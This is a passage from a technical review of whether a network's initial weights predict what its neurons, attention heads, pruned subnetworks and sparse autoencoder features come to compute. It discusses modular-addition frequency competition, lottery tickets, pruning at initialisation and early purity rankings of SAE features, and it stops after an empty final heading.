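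Take two frequencies in one neuron, with p = 23 and no misalignment, and let α = √2β for both, a ratio that the equations preserve. The solution is then

β(t) = β₀ / (1 − 46β₀t)

If frequency A starts at 0.020 and frequency B at 0.016, they develop like this:

| Time | β of A | β of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.061 | 4.1 |
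| 1.05 | 0.588 | 0.070 | 8.4 |

The formula goes to infinity at time 1.09 for A and 1.36 for B. Real weights stay finite because the equations stop applying once the weights are large enough to affect the network's outputs, and by then A already dominates.

Phase can reverse this result. If A starts a third of a turn out of alignment, cos Δ is negative and A shrinks by about 5% before it begins to grow. Its formula then goes to infinity at time 1.59, later than B's. At time 1.3, B has reached 0.37 and A only 0.075, so B wins despite starting smaller. If A starts only a sixth of a turn out of alignment, its formula goes to infinity at time 1.18 and A still wins.

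He and colleagues prove that when frequencies start at equal size, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably wins. Their summary suggests a broader proof, but the evidence for the effect of size comes from the equations themselves and from simulations, in which frequencies with larger starts and smaller misalignments ended up larger. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the idea that some small subnetworks start with favourable weights. They also describe it as a competition, but in this early phase the winner just grows faster, and no frequency slows another's growth.

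The theory also predicts how many neurons will end up with each frequency. Random starts favour none of the 11 frequencies, so each should have about an eleventh of the 512 neurons, or about 47. Predicting these counts doesn't require looking at the weights, but predicting which neurons will have frequency 3 requires measuring every neuron's starting waves.

### The winner shows before the network generalises

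A network trained on only part of the addition table often memorises that part first and answers new pairs correctly only much later, sometimes suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". To produce it, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs and used weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on the other training pairs was still zero, and it memorised those later. Once it had memorised all the training pairs, its accuracy on the test pairs was about 70%, but only because most of them were mirror images of training pairs, and it failed on all the others.

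At that stage, around step 2,200, individual neurons already leaned towards one frequency, with traces of the others mixed in. Weight decay then removed the traces while the leading frequency kept growing. The test loss fell sharply until about step 10,000, and a slow clean-up followed. The weights therefore contained signs of the final solution while the network still failed on every pair that was new in both orders, but an observer had to know to look for frequencies to recognise them.

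### When frequencies share weights, or chance matters less

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a looser version of the same rule in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. Their networks first turn each number into a vector, usually of 128 values, and all the neurons read from this shared table of vectors. The table starts with every frequency, but only three to five survive training. Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten starting tables, varying the other weights and the choice of training data. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When they changed the starting strength by hand, a frequency much stronger than the rest survived in nearly every run, and a much weaker one rarely did.

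A classifier that separated surviving frequencies from the rest by their starting strength and early growth was right 83.8% of the time. That may be no better than always predicting that a frequency will not survive. With p = 59, which the paper uses in at least one experiment, there are 29 frequencies, so that prediction would be right 83% of the time if five survive and 90% if three do.

The frequencies in these networks also affect one another. One frequency alone could not do the addition, two left a considerable loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. In another test, Ding and colleagues started two frequencies at high strength and all the others near zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes one of the near-zero frequencies also recovered. A forecast based on each frequency's own starting values would not predict these recoveries.

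In both studies, the inputs favour no frequency. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) changed this in *Alternating Gradient Flows* by representing each number as a shifted copy of one pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons learned the waves in order of strength, starting with the strongest.

The theory applies to very small starting weights. At first, every neuron is too small to affect the output. It quickly turns towards whatever would most reduce the remaining error, and slowly grows. When a neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, the loss drops, the remaining error changes, and the other small neurons turn towards the next wave. The minimum wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes that wait eight times longer, other things being equal. In this network, the data determine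 which features form and in what order, and the starting weights determine only which neurons carry them.

### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

In a network with just one ReLU neuron, that neuron need not end up with a single frequency, even if at least one pair of numbers activates it at the start. Memana (2026) proves this in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, answering an open question.

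In the simplest counterexample, only the pair 0 + 0 activates the neuron, and the neuron's output weight for the correct answer, 0, is lower than its other output weights. The neuron's response makes the network's answer worse, so training reduces the response to zero. No pair then activates the neuron, so its weights stop changing. Apart from a constant, each list of weights is now a single spike at the number 0. A spike contains all frequencies equally, so with p = 23 each frequency has an eleventh of the total. In another counterexample, the frequencies are spread just as evenly, but the neuron stays active and memorises one entry of the addition table.

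Memana shows that the probability of random starting weights producing these cases is above zero but can be extremely small. In the simplest case, exactly one of the 529 pairs must activate the neuron. If the starting weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

The result also doesn't contradict the equations of He and colleagues, which assume a squaring activation. Unlike ReLU, squaring has no flat region where a neuron can get stuck. Memana's proofs do not cover Adam, the optimiser used to train the 512-neuron network. The counterexample does rule out a universal law for ReLU neurons. Even with ReLU and a single-frequency start, He and colleagues saw small amounts of other frequencies appear during training.

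### Three induction circuits in one small transformer

Similar calculations are possible for attention heads. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study transformers that have attention heads but no neurons, on tasks such as the copying that induction heads perform. They describe each head's weights as a sum of elementary actions, such as attending to the previous token or looking for a token that matches what an earlier head recorded. They prove that if the weights start as such a sum, training on the average of all possible data keeps them in that form. A model in that form with two layers and one head per layer can be described with only 28 numbers. In experiments, models that started with other weights moved towards this form, though Musat and colleagues do not prove that this always happens.

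In the two-layer model, four of the 28 numbers account for most of what the model does. Three make up an induction head and its helper, and the fourth stores fixed associations between tokens, such as "Alan" and "Turing". The fixed associations develop first and weaken the training signal for the induction head, because the model already answers many examples correctly without it. If 10% of the tokens are too rare to have a stored partner, and 10% of the common tokens appear with an unusual partner, the induction head gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, of the signal it would otherwise receive. A head's development therefore depends on its own starting weights and on what the rest of the network has already learned.

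With three layers and one head in each, the model can build an induction circuit in three ways:

| Circuit | Head that records the previous token | Head that finds the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | layer 1 | layer 2 |
| 1–3 | layer 1 | layer 3 |
| 2–3 | layer 2 | layer 3 |

Musat and colleagues varied the starting strengths of two links and noted which circuit formed. Circuit 1–2 uses the first link, through which layer 2 reads layer 1's record. Circuit 2–3 uses the second, through which layer 3 reads layer 2's record.

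Circuit 2–3 wins if its own link starts strong, as one would expect of any circuit. But circuit 1–3 also seems to benefit from a strong 1–2 link, which it doesn't use, and circuit 1–2 seems to win only if both links start strong, though it uses only one.

The reason is probably that only some circuits can share heads. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 use the same head in layer 1 and find the match in different layers, so both can develop at once. Circuit 2–3 interferes with both. It needs layer 2 to record the previous token, while circuit 1–2 needs it to find the match. It also needs layer 3 to read from layer 2, while circuit 1–3 needs it to read from layer 1. Musat and colleagues suggest that a strong 2–3 link helps circuit 1–2 indirectly, by promoting circuit 2–3, which holds back circuit 1–3. The training curves of 12 runs appear to fit this account.

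It would also explain why some boundaries between the outcomes are sharp. Near a boundary between circuit 2–3 and another circuit, a tiny change in the starting weights leads to a different circuit. The boundary between circuits 1–2 and 1–3 is gradual, as expected for circuits that can develop together. The model is fully predictable in principle, but near a sharp boundary a small error in measuring the starting weights would produce the wrong forecast.

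### Neurons with the same behaviour and different futures

The balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can matter as much as their size. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analyse a network of two hidden neurons with no activation function, which makes the equations solvable. If h is a neuron's outgoing weight and w its list of incoming weights, the imbalance

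λ = h² − ‖w‖²

stays constant throughout training. The speed at which the neuron learns depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the relationship in the data. With s = 1, k is 2 for a balanced neuron and 3.6 for one with λ = 3.

The two neurons are learning the same relationship. If the faster one finishes before the slower one has properly begun, it learns the whole relationship by itself. Its progress leaves less for the slower neuron to learn, which reduces s for that neuron and slows it further. If the imbalances are similar, both neurons learn a part. In simulations of networks with activation functions, Jarvis and colleagues show that ReLU neurons can specialise and that sigmoidal neurons can fail to. Earlier work had found the opposite pattern and attributed it to the activation function. In Jarvis and colleagues' simulations with two neurons, the strongest influence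 on specialisation was how unequal the starting output weights were.

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) uses the same conserved quantity to construct neurons that start out behaving identically but take on different roles. A ReLU neuron with outgoing weight a and incoming weights w contributes a × max(w·x, 0) to the output. Doubling a and halving w leaves this contribution unchanged for every input x, but it changes how the neuron learns. A training step changes w in proportion to a, and the same change turns a short w through a larger angle than a long one. The direction of w, which determines what the neuron responds to, therefore turns at a rate proportional to a/‖w‖.

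Wang starts eight neurons with the same direction, each contributing an eighth of the total. They have to learn one feature, which lies in a different direction. The imbalance a² − ‖w‖² is +32 for one neuron and −32 for the other seven, so the first has an a of about 5.7 and a ‖w‖ of about 0.02, and the others have these values reversed. Given the same error, the first neuron's direction turns about 65,000 times faster than the others'.

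That neuron turned towards the feature, and its contribution rose from an eighth to the whole while those of the other seven fell to zero. When all eight neurons had the same imbalance, they learned the feature together and each still contributed an eighth. Both networks ended up making the same predictions.

Wang proves that the slow neurons never catch up if the inputs follow a normal distribution, the starting direction is within 60 degrees of the feature, and the imbalance is large enough. The fast neuron removes the error so quickly that too little remains to turn the others.

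The effect also occurs when neurons are not exact copies. In another experiment, eight neurons with different starting directions had two features to learn, and changing only the imbalances changed which neurons learned them. This worked in all 20 runs for two assignments that each had one favoured neuron near each feature. When both favoured neurons started closer to the same feature, other neurons could keep part of the second feature.

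Early tracking is hard here because the eight neurons have the same firing pattern at the start, and removing any one of them changes the output by the same amount. Recording activity or testing by ablation would therefore rank them equally. Only the weights show which one will learn the feature, and even this can become harder to detect because weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially during training.

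### Assumptions that large models may not meet

Most of these calculations depend on small starting weights. The equations for modular addition hold only while the network's answers are still nearly uniform, and Kunin and colleagues derive their theory for starting weights that approach zero. Neurons may settle on a single frequency under broader conditions, since all 512 neurons of He and colleagues did so from a standard random start, after some rescaling. But this does not establish that the equations can be used to predict each neuron's frequency from such a start.

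Researchers also knew the task in advance. They could list the 11 possible frequencies before training because the problem was addition, and the three possible induction circuits because the model had three heads. No one has a list like this for the features of a language model. Musat and colleagues also assume that tokens are interchangeable apart from their fixed partners, that the vectors for different tokens and positions are all perpendicular, and that part of each head stays fixed during training. Words in ordinary text are not interchangeable, and ordinary training changes every part of a head.

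The simplest equations also ignore interactions between neurons. This approximation fails once the network's answers improve, because all the neurons then respond to the same shrinking error. Wang solved a case with these interactions, but it had one feature and eight neurons that started as copies of one another. Pythia 1B has more than a hundred thousand neurons, and the training signal for a neuron in a low layer depends on everything above it.

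Many neurons may never acquire a single role. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule. With the ReLU activation function, 15.7% of the active neurons aligned closely with one cluster and its rule, compared with almost none for random directions. About a third of these specialised neurons still got half or less of their activity from their own cluster. With GELU, a smoother activation function, 77.7% of the active neurons specialised, but only a ninth as many neurons were active.

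Finally, a forecast has to be calculated from the starting weights. Pythia's public checkpoints include these weights, but the public checkpoints for OLMo 1B and OLMoE begin only after training has changed them.

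## Subnetworks that can be picked out before training

When nobody can calculate what a unit will become, an experiment can still test whether some starting weights are better than others. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the best-known one. It starts from a network with random weights and a saved copy of them:

1. Train the network.
2. Prune it, which means removing the weights that ended up smallest, for example 20% of them.
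3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the saved copy.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 2 until few weights are left.

The mask records which weights survive pruning. The surviving weights form a smaller network, which is called a winning ticket if, trained alone from its original starting values, it matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that every large random network contains a winning ticket.

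Frankle and Carbin tested image classifiers. Lenet reads handwritten digits, and the others sort small photographs into ten categories:

| Network | Weights | Share left in ticket | Accuracy compared with full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 3.6% | about the same |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points higher |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points higher |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points higher |
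| Resnet-18 | 274,000 | 27.1% | the same (90.5%) |
| VGG-19 | 20 million | 1.5% | at least as high |

The last two networks produced tickets only when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was low or rose gradually at the start.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting values. Lenet then fell below the full network's accuracy when 21% of its weights were left, compared with 2.9% when it kept the original values. The starting values therefore mattered as well as the mask. The weights in tickets moved further during training than the others did, so their starting values weren't simply close to their final ones.

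But the mask comes from the trained network, so this method traces backward. It shows that a good subnetwork existed, not that anyone could have found it in advance. The number of ways to choose which 3.6% of Lenet's weights to keep has about 18,000 digits. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but they did not test this.

### When resetting to the start fails

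The original result did not carry over to larger networks under standard training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) compared tickets with two controls that had the same number of weights. The original paper mislabelled its ResNet-20 network as Resnet-18.

| Network | Full network | Ticket reset to step 0 | Same mask, new starting values | Random mask |
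|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |

In the three larger networks, the original starting values were worth almost nothing.

The remedy was rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. The tickets matched the full networks when the rewind point was at least about 0.8% of the way through training for ResNet-20, 1.6% for VGG-16 and 5.5% for ResNet-50.

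Frankle and colleagues linked this to the order of the training examples. They trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same point with different data orders, then tested networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error stayed low along the whole line, both copies had reached essentially the same solution. The sparsest tickets matched the full network only when they passed this test. Earlier in training, before the subnetworks could pass it, the order of the examples could still lead to a different solution, so the starting weights alone did not determine the outcome in these networks.

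### Choosing the mask in advance

A mask is a forecast only if it is chosen without training the network first. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four methods that score every weight at the start and remove the lowest-scoring ones. Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its size. SNIP multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, to estimate how much the weight affects the loss. GraSP estimates how removing the weight would change the gradient. SynFlow uses no data and adds up the strength of all the paths from input to output that pass through the weight.

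These methods generally beat random pruning but did worse than pruning after training. In VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 93% for magnitude pruning after training.

To test whether the methods had identified particular weights, Frankle and colleagues shuffled each mask within its layers. If a mask keeps 100 of a layer's 1,000 weights, the shuffled version keeps 100 chosen at random. For all four methods, accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new starting values did not lower accuracy either. With GraSP, even keeping the weights it ranked worst made no difference. Shuffling the mask did lower accuracy when they pruned by magnitude after training.

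The four methods had therefore found a useful density for each layer, but not which individual weights to keep. Magnitude pruning produces different densities because networks usually start with a different spread of weights in each layer, so a single cutoff removes more weights from some layers than from others. When every layer started with the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) chose masks at random, using simple preset densities for each layer, and these masks matched or beat the existing methods for pruning at initialisation.

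Information about particular weights did appear during training, but slowly. When Frankle and colleagues applied magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow at later steps, accuracy rose and shuffling began to reduce it. In ResNet-20, magnitude pruning did not match a ticket rewound to step 1,000 until it was applied at step 25,000. The ticket's mask came from the end of training.

The four scoring rules that failed all score each weight separately, although how useful a weight is depends on which others remain, so their failure doesn't show that forecasting is impossible. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) instead freeze the weights and learn a probability of keeping each one, adjusting all the probabilities together. With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, their method reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9%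 for a rewound ticket and 70.2% for SynFlow, the best older method they tested that scores weights separately.

That search began after 3,000 steps of ordinary training, but Arora and Teuscher also ran a version directly on the random starting weights. Shuffling the masks it found or drawing new starting values lowered accuracy, so particular starting weights can matter, and a search can find useful ones before training changes them. But the search goes through the training data as many times as training does. It also looks for any subnetwork that works, which may not be the one the full network would have come to rely on.

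### What the first epochs add

Part of what early training adds is the sign of each weight. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, trained ResNet-50 with several methods that end with 10% of the weights. One of them, AC/DC, alternates between training all the weights and training only some of them. They then started new networks from the AC/DC mask, with either the signs or the sizes of the learned weights:

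| Starting point for the new network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned signs, random sizes | 74.9% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 74.0% |
| Learned sizes, random signs | 70.9% |
| Random signs and sizes | 70.6% |

The original AC/DC network had reached 74.7%, so the signs and the mask were enough to recover its accuracy. About half of the final signs differed from the starting signs, as expected by chance, so the starting signs in these networks barely predicted the final ones. Most of the changes happened by epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so the signs at that point predicted the final ones fairly well.

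*AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) likewise finds that most surviving weights have their final signs by the end of warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate rises, though this count includes weights whose signs never changed. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) produced masks with signs that let any randomly initialised network train to nearly the accuracy of the full one. All these masks came from networks that had already been trained, so the results don't show that the masks could be identified before training.

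Signs seem to be much more stable in language models. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, trained a transformer from scratch and found that most weights kept their starting signs. In models ranging from about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, changes of sign became rarer as size increased. Their explanation is that a weight has to pass close to zero to change sign. If no single training step can jump across that region, then

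P(at least k sign changes) ≤ h × gᵏ⁻¹

where h is the chance that a weight ever comes close to zero and g is an upper limit on the chance that it returns after moving away. If both are 0.1, at most 10% of weights change sign once and at most 1% change twice.

The two sets of results come from different architectures and training methods, so they need not conflict. A stable sign also does not show that a weight had its function from the start. Sakai and Ichikawa found that the final signs are statistically almost indistinguishable from random ones.

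### Tickets in terms of features

A mask shows which weights survive but not what they compute. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied a small network in which they could read both. The network learns a logical formula made of four-input clauses, and the correct answer is yes if all four inputs of at least one clause are on.

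The network first mixes its inputs, so the weights of its hidden neurons look patternless. Multiplying these weights by the mixing matrix gives each neuron's effective weights on the original inputs. Each neuron has four effective weights for each clause, and Bebchuk and Shavit call each pair of a neuron and a clause a site.

A code is a pattern of weight signs at a site that helps with the task. The code is four positive weights in a neuron that pushes the answer towards yes, and one positive and three negative weights in a neuron that pushes it towards no. A site is a near-code if at most one of its four weights has the wrong sign or is too weak. For example, the weights 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5 are a near-code in a neuron that pushes towards yes, because only −0.1 doesn't fit.

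Bebchuk and Shavit trained a network with 32 hidden neurons and 512 first-layer weights, then used it to choose a mask that kept half of them. For comparison, they trained networks with random masks of the same size. The start here means the state after masking and before sparse training:

| Network | Near-codes among all sites at the start | Near-codes at the start among final code sites | Final accuracy |
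|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 37.0% | 54.6% | 73.6% |
| Ticket from initialisation | 37.1% | 69.3% | 76.7% |
| Ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 39.4% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| Full network | 38.9% | 59.4% | 77.1% |

The random masks and the tickets from initialisation had the same overall share of near-codes. The tickets' advantage was that more of their near-codes were at sites that later became codes.

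Even with random masks, near-codes were more common among the final code sites than among sites in general. Judging by the percentages, a near-code was roughly twice as likely as another site to become a code. For tickets from initialisation, the ratio was nearly four. But the ticket masks came from a network that had already been trained, and the third network had already trained for ten epochs. The ratios for the random masks and the full network, about 2 and 2.3, are therefore a better guide to what can be predicted from the starting weights.

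Many near-codes failed to become codes, especially in neurons that had near-codes for many clauses. A forecast based on only one site leaves out this competition among near-codes, much as a forecast for one frequency in modular addition can leave out the effects of the other frequencies.

A mask also changes what the network computes. Each effective weight is a sum over many first-layer weights, so removing some of them can flip its sign. In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit masked the untrained network, keeping 25% of its weights. The masked network had 85.6% accuracy before training and 96.3% after. The mask contained much of what the full network had learned, so some of the codes in a ticket were not in the original untrained network.

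Bebchuk and Shavit also tried forward prediction, choosing masks at the start or within the first 20 epochs based on how close each site was to a code and whether it was moving closer. These masks were only slightly more accurate than masks based on weight size at the same epoch, but they recovered considerably more codes. However, as with the frequencies in modular addition, researchers have to know the clauses in advance.

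### From a subnetwork to a single neuron

A ticket provides little information about which neuron will do which job. Masks remove individual weights, and a neuron can lose many of them and still function. In the 2020 tests of pruning at initialisation, magnitude pruning completely removed fewer than 1% of the neurons in each of four networks.

A neuron's job can also move to another neuron during training. In the toy network, only 53% of the full network's codes reappeared at the same neuron when Bebchuk and Shavit trained the ticket from initialisation, compared with 20% for a random mask. The share was higher when they counted codes that reappeared at any neuron. In one run, training moved a code from the neuron where it had started to a less crowded one, so someone who had assigned that clause to the first neuron would have identified the code correctly but not its final location. If the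 code had stayed, the first neuron would have ended up with codes for four clauses instead of three.

Like the numbering of attention heads, the numbering of neurons does not carry over between networks with different random starting weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied one network's mask to another with different starting weights and found that the mask worked poorly. It worked much better after they rearranged it to pair neurons with similar activity. However, they had to train both full networks to find the pairs, and even the rearranged mask did not work well from step 0.

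A winning ticket is therefore evidence that a group of weights can learn the task together from certain starting values. It doesn't show that any one neuron in the group had a fixed role. Yang applies the lottery idea to individual SAE features instead, but does not claim that the early favourites could be retrained alone to full performance.

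## Ranking a sparse autoencoder's features early in its training

Yang's main experiment follows the features of an SAE as the SAE trains on a frozen language model, so it tracks the development of a tool for studying the model rather than the development of the model itself. The forecasting problem is similar, though, because the aim is to tell after 5% of the SAE's training which of its features will end up responding to one kind of word.

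Features are easy to track here because each keeps the same index as the SAE trains. Yang also offers a theory of why features should become predictable at a particular point in training, based on how a group of identical units splits up.

### When a single group becomes unstable

The theory starts from a probe, a small model that reads a network's activity without affecting it. Yang's probe is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the activity as K overlapping round clouds of equal size, each centred on a point called a prototype. The precision β is one divided by a cloud's variance, so a higher β means narrower clouds. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts β to make the observed activity as probable as possible.

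When all K prototypes sit at the average of the data, which Yang calls the symmetric state, each has an equal share of every data point and nothing pulls them apart. Whether they stay together depends on how they respond to a small disturbance.

Two prototypes on a line are enough to show this. Let the data have mean 0 and variance σ², and move one prototype to +ε and the other to −ε. Apart from terms that don't depend on ε, the probe's loss is

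loss = βε²/2 − average of ln cosh(βzε)

where z is a data point. For small x, ln cosh(x) is about x²/2, so

loss ≈ (βε²/2)(1 − βσ²)

The 1 in the bracket is the penalty for moving away from the centre, and βσ² is the gain from letting each prototype account for the points on its own side. When βσ² is below 1, the penalty is larger and the prototypes return to the centre. Above 1, they move further apart until higher-order terms stop them.

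For K prototypes in many dimensions, Yang calculates how the loss curves in each independent direction of movement. This curvature is an eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives:

eigenvalue = (β/K)(1 − βσ²)

σ² is now the variance of the data along the direction in question. A positive eigenvalue means the prototypes return after a disturbance, and a negative one means they separate. As β rises, the eigenvalue turns negative first in the direction where the data vary most, at the critical value

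β_c = 1 / λ_max(Cov z)

Cov z is the covariance matrix of the activity, and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue, the variance along that widest direction.

If data has variances of 4, 1 and 1 in three perpendicular directions, λ_max is 4 and β_c is 0.25. At β = 0.2, the factor 1 − βσ² is +0.2 in the widest direction, and the symmetric state is stable. At β = 0.3, the factor is −0.2 in that direction but still +0.7 in the other two, so the prototypes separate only along the widest direction. Yang checked the formula on artificial data by computing the curvature numerically, and the critical value from the formula matched the numerical one to four decimal places.

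The negative eigenvalue applies only to movements that cancel out across the prototypes. If all the prototypes move the same way, they leave the centre of the data, and the loss pushes them back whatever β is. Past β_c, some prototypes therefore move one way and others the opposite way. Small initial differences and the higher-order terms determine which prototypes go which way, since the eigenvalue is the same for every way of dividing them. This is the "lottery" of the paper's title.

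Yang also argues that a prototype tends to keep the direction in which it first moves. The proof requires the prototype's starting displacement to exceed the noise of training by a factor s, with s² > (d − 1)/2 in d dimensions. In a simulation with 200 prototypes in 10 dimensions, the rank correlation between starting and final positions along a reference direction was 0.95. In 10 dimensions s has to be only about 2, but in the 768 dimensions of the activity that Yang's SAE reads, it would have to be about 20.

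The step from prototypes to SAE features is an analogy, as Yang doesn't derive an SAE's behaviour from the SAE's loss. The prototypes in the calculation all start at the same point, whereas an SAE's features start in different random directions. Also, only one direction in the data is unstable at the crossing, while a trained SAE's features point in many directions. More directions do become unstable as β rises further.

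### From early purity to final purity

The SAE in the main experiment reads layer 6 of Pythia-160M. It has 2,048 features, of which 64 can be active on any token. Yang trained it from three random seeds, for 20,000 steps each, and saved about 55 checkpoints.

To score the features, Yang ran each checkpoint on 50,000 tokens of Wikipedia text that a program had labelled with 15 parts of speech. A feature's purity is the share of its 100 most strongly activating tokens that carry the most common label among them. If 82 of the 100 are nouns and no other label is more common, purity is 0.82. Yang then ranked the features by purity at each checkpoint and compared the order with the final one:

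| Training step | Share of training | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.9% | 0.06 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 464 | 2.3% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

Yang puts the onset at step 261, when the scatter within each class of tokens peaks relative to the distance between classes. Purity predicts almost nothing before that step, but the correlation climbs quickly afterwards.

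At step 1,000, the tenth of features with the highest purity went on to a final average of 0.82. The lowest tenth reached 0.47.

In the abstract and on Yang's demonstration page, the top tenth has more than 12 times the baseline purity, where the baseline is the 1/15 chance of guessing one of 15 labels. But purity counts whichever label is most common, and nouns alone make up 21% of the tokens, so 100 tokens drawn at random have an average purity of 0.22. The body of the paper uses this higher baseline, which makes the top tenth less than four times as pure as chance.

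The average over all features is a better baseline for a ranking than chance, because most trained features are purer than chance anyway. In one of the three runs, the average purity after training was about 0.58, while the tenth of features that ranked highest early on reached 0.80. Choosing features by their early purity therefore raised final purity by about 0.22, or a factor of 1.4. The lowest-ranked tenth still ended well above chance, at 0.47, so a low early score doesn't mean a feature will stay impure.

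The correlation of 0.41 means that early scores only partly predict final scores. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, a little over a quarter of the features in the early top tenth would also be in the final top tenth, compared with a tenth by chance. Yang therefore presents the early ranking as a way to screen features, and says that they still need the full training.

### Purity predicting purity

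Yang sorted the features into five groups by how common their strongest tokens were and found correlations between 0.37 and 0.51 in every group, so very common words alone don't explain the result. They might have, because "the" is nearly always a determiner, and a feature that responds only to it therefore has high purity. The size of the SAE also made little difference. The correlation was 0.26 with 256 features and between 0.32 and 0.41 with larger numbers, up to 8,192.

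The pattern also appeared in the older SAE design that penalises activity. In one run, the features ranked in the top tenth early in training ended at 0.64 and those in the bottom tenth at 0.35, while the average over all features was 0.39. About half of this SAE's features were active on every token, which probably explains why its features were less selective.

Other early measurements were weak predictors of final purity. The concentration of a feature's activity had a correlation with final purity of about zero in the main SAE and −0.28 in the older design. The similarity between a feature's early and final firing patterns had a correlation of 0.20, but it can't be used for forecasting because calculating it requires the finished SAE.

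Contrary to what Yang concludes, these weak results don't rule out the trivial explanation that any property of a feature predicts its own later value, because they test whether other properties predict purity. A test of the trivial explanation would check, for instance, whether early concentration predicts final concentration. If it does so as well as early purity predicts final purity, the purity result may reflect only that features change gradually. The theory doesn't help to decide this, since it predicts a positive correlation but not its size, and gradual change would also produce one.

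The experiment also shows less about function than is suggested by "identity", Yang's word for what the lottery assigns. It shows that a feature's degree of purity persists, but not that its label does. A feature that responded mainly to nouns at step 1,000 and mainly to verbs at the end would count as a success if it were equally selective both times. Yang notes this limit in a figure caption. Forecasting a feature's function would require predicting its label as well.

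Yang has evidence that firing patterns settle early. When Yang matched each checkpoint's features to those of the finished SAE, their average similarity rose from 0.13 at the start to 0.92 by step 1,212. But the matching used Hungarian assignment, which can pair features that have different numbers. Yang found that this method inflates the purity correlation, giving 0.30 at step 46, compared with 0.03 when features are matched by number. The purity ranking by number was still far from settled at step 2,154. Purity also depends on only 100 tokens, so it can change while most of the firing pattern stays the same.

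Part of speech is a coarse label, too. A feature that responds to names of cities and one that responds to any noun can both have a purity of 1, while a feature for legal language may score poorly because it responds to nouns, verbs and adjectives. Using only 15 labels also favors small SAEs. Median purity fell from 0.725 with 256 features to 0.37 with 8,192, although the larger SAE reconstructed the activity much better. Yang therefore advises against choosing a small SAE because of its higher purity.

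### The same features under different numbers

A ranking of numbered features applies to only one SAE, because another random seed assigns the numbers to different features. Gerasimov and colleagues studied the separate question of whether a feature will exist at all by training 96 SAEs on layer 7 of the language model GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

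For the features that nearly always reappear, chance mostly affects which index number they get, rather than whether the SAE learns them. The purity correlation recurs across Yang's three seeds, but these results don't show that features for the same words rank highest each time.

A feature with high purity isn't necessarily reproducible either. The features that rarely reappeared in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation, and a feature that responds only to commas would have perfect purity. The reproducible features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics, which can include several parts of speech.

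Paulo and Belrose found that their larger SAEs shared far fewer features between seeds. They conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On that view, a feature that ranks high early in training in Yang's experiment is a part of the SAE that is likely to become selective. Finding out whether the language model relies on anything similar would take a separate test.

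### Directions that hardly move

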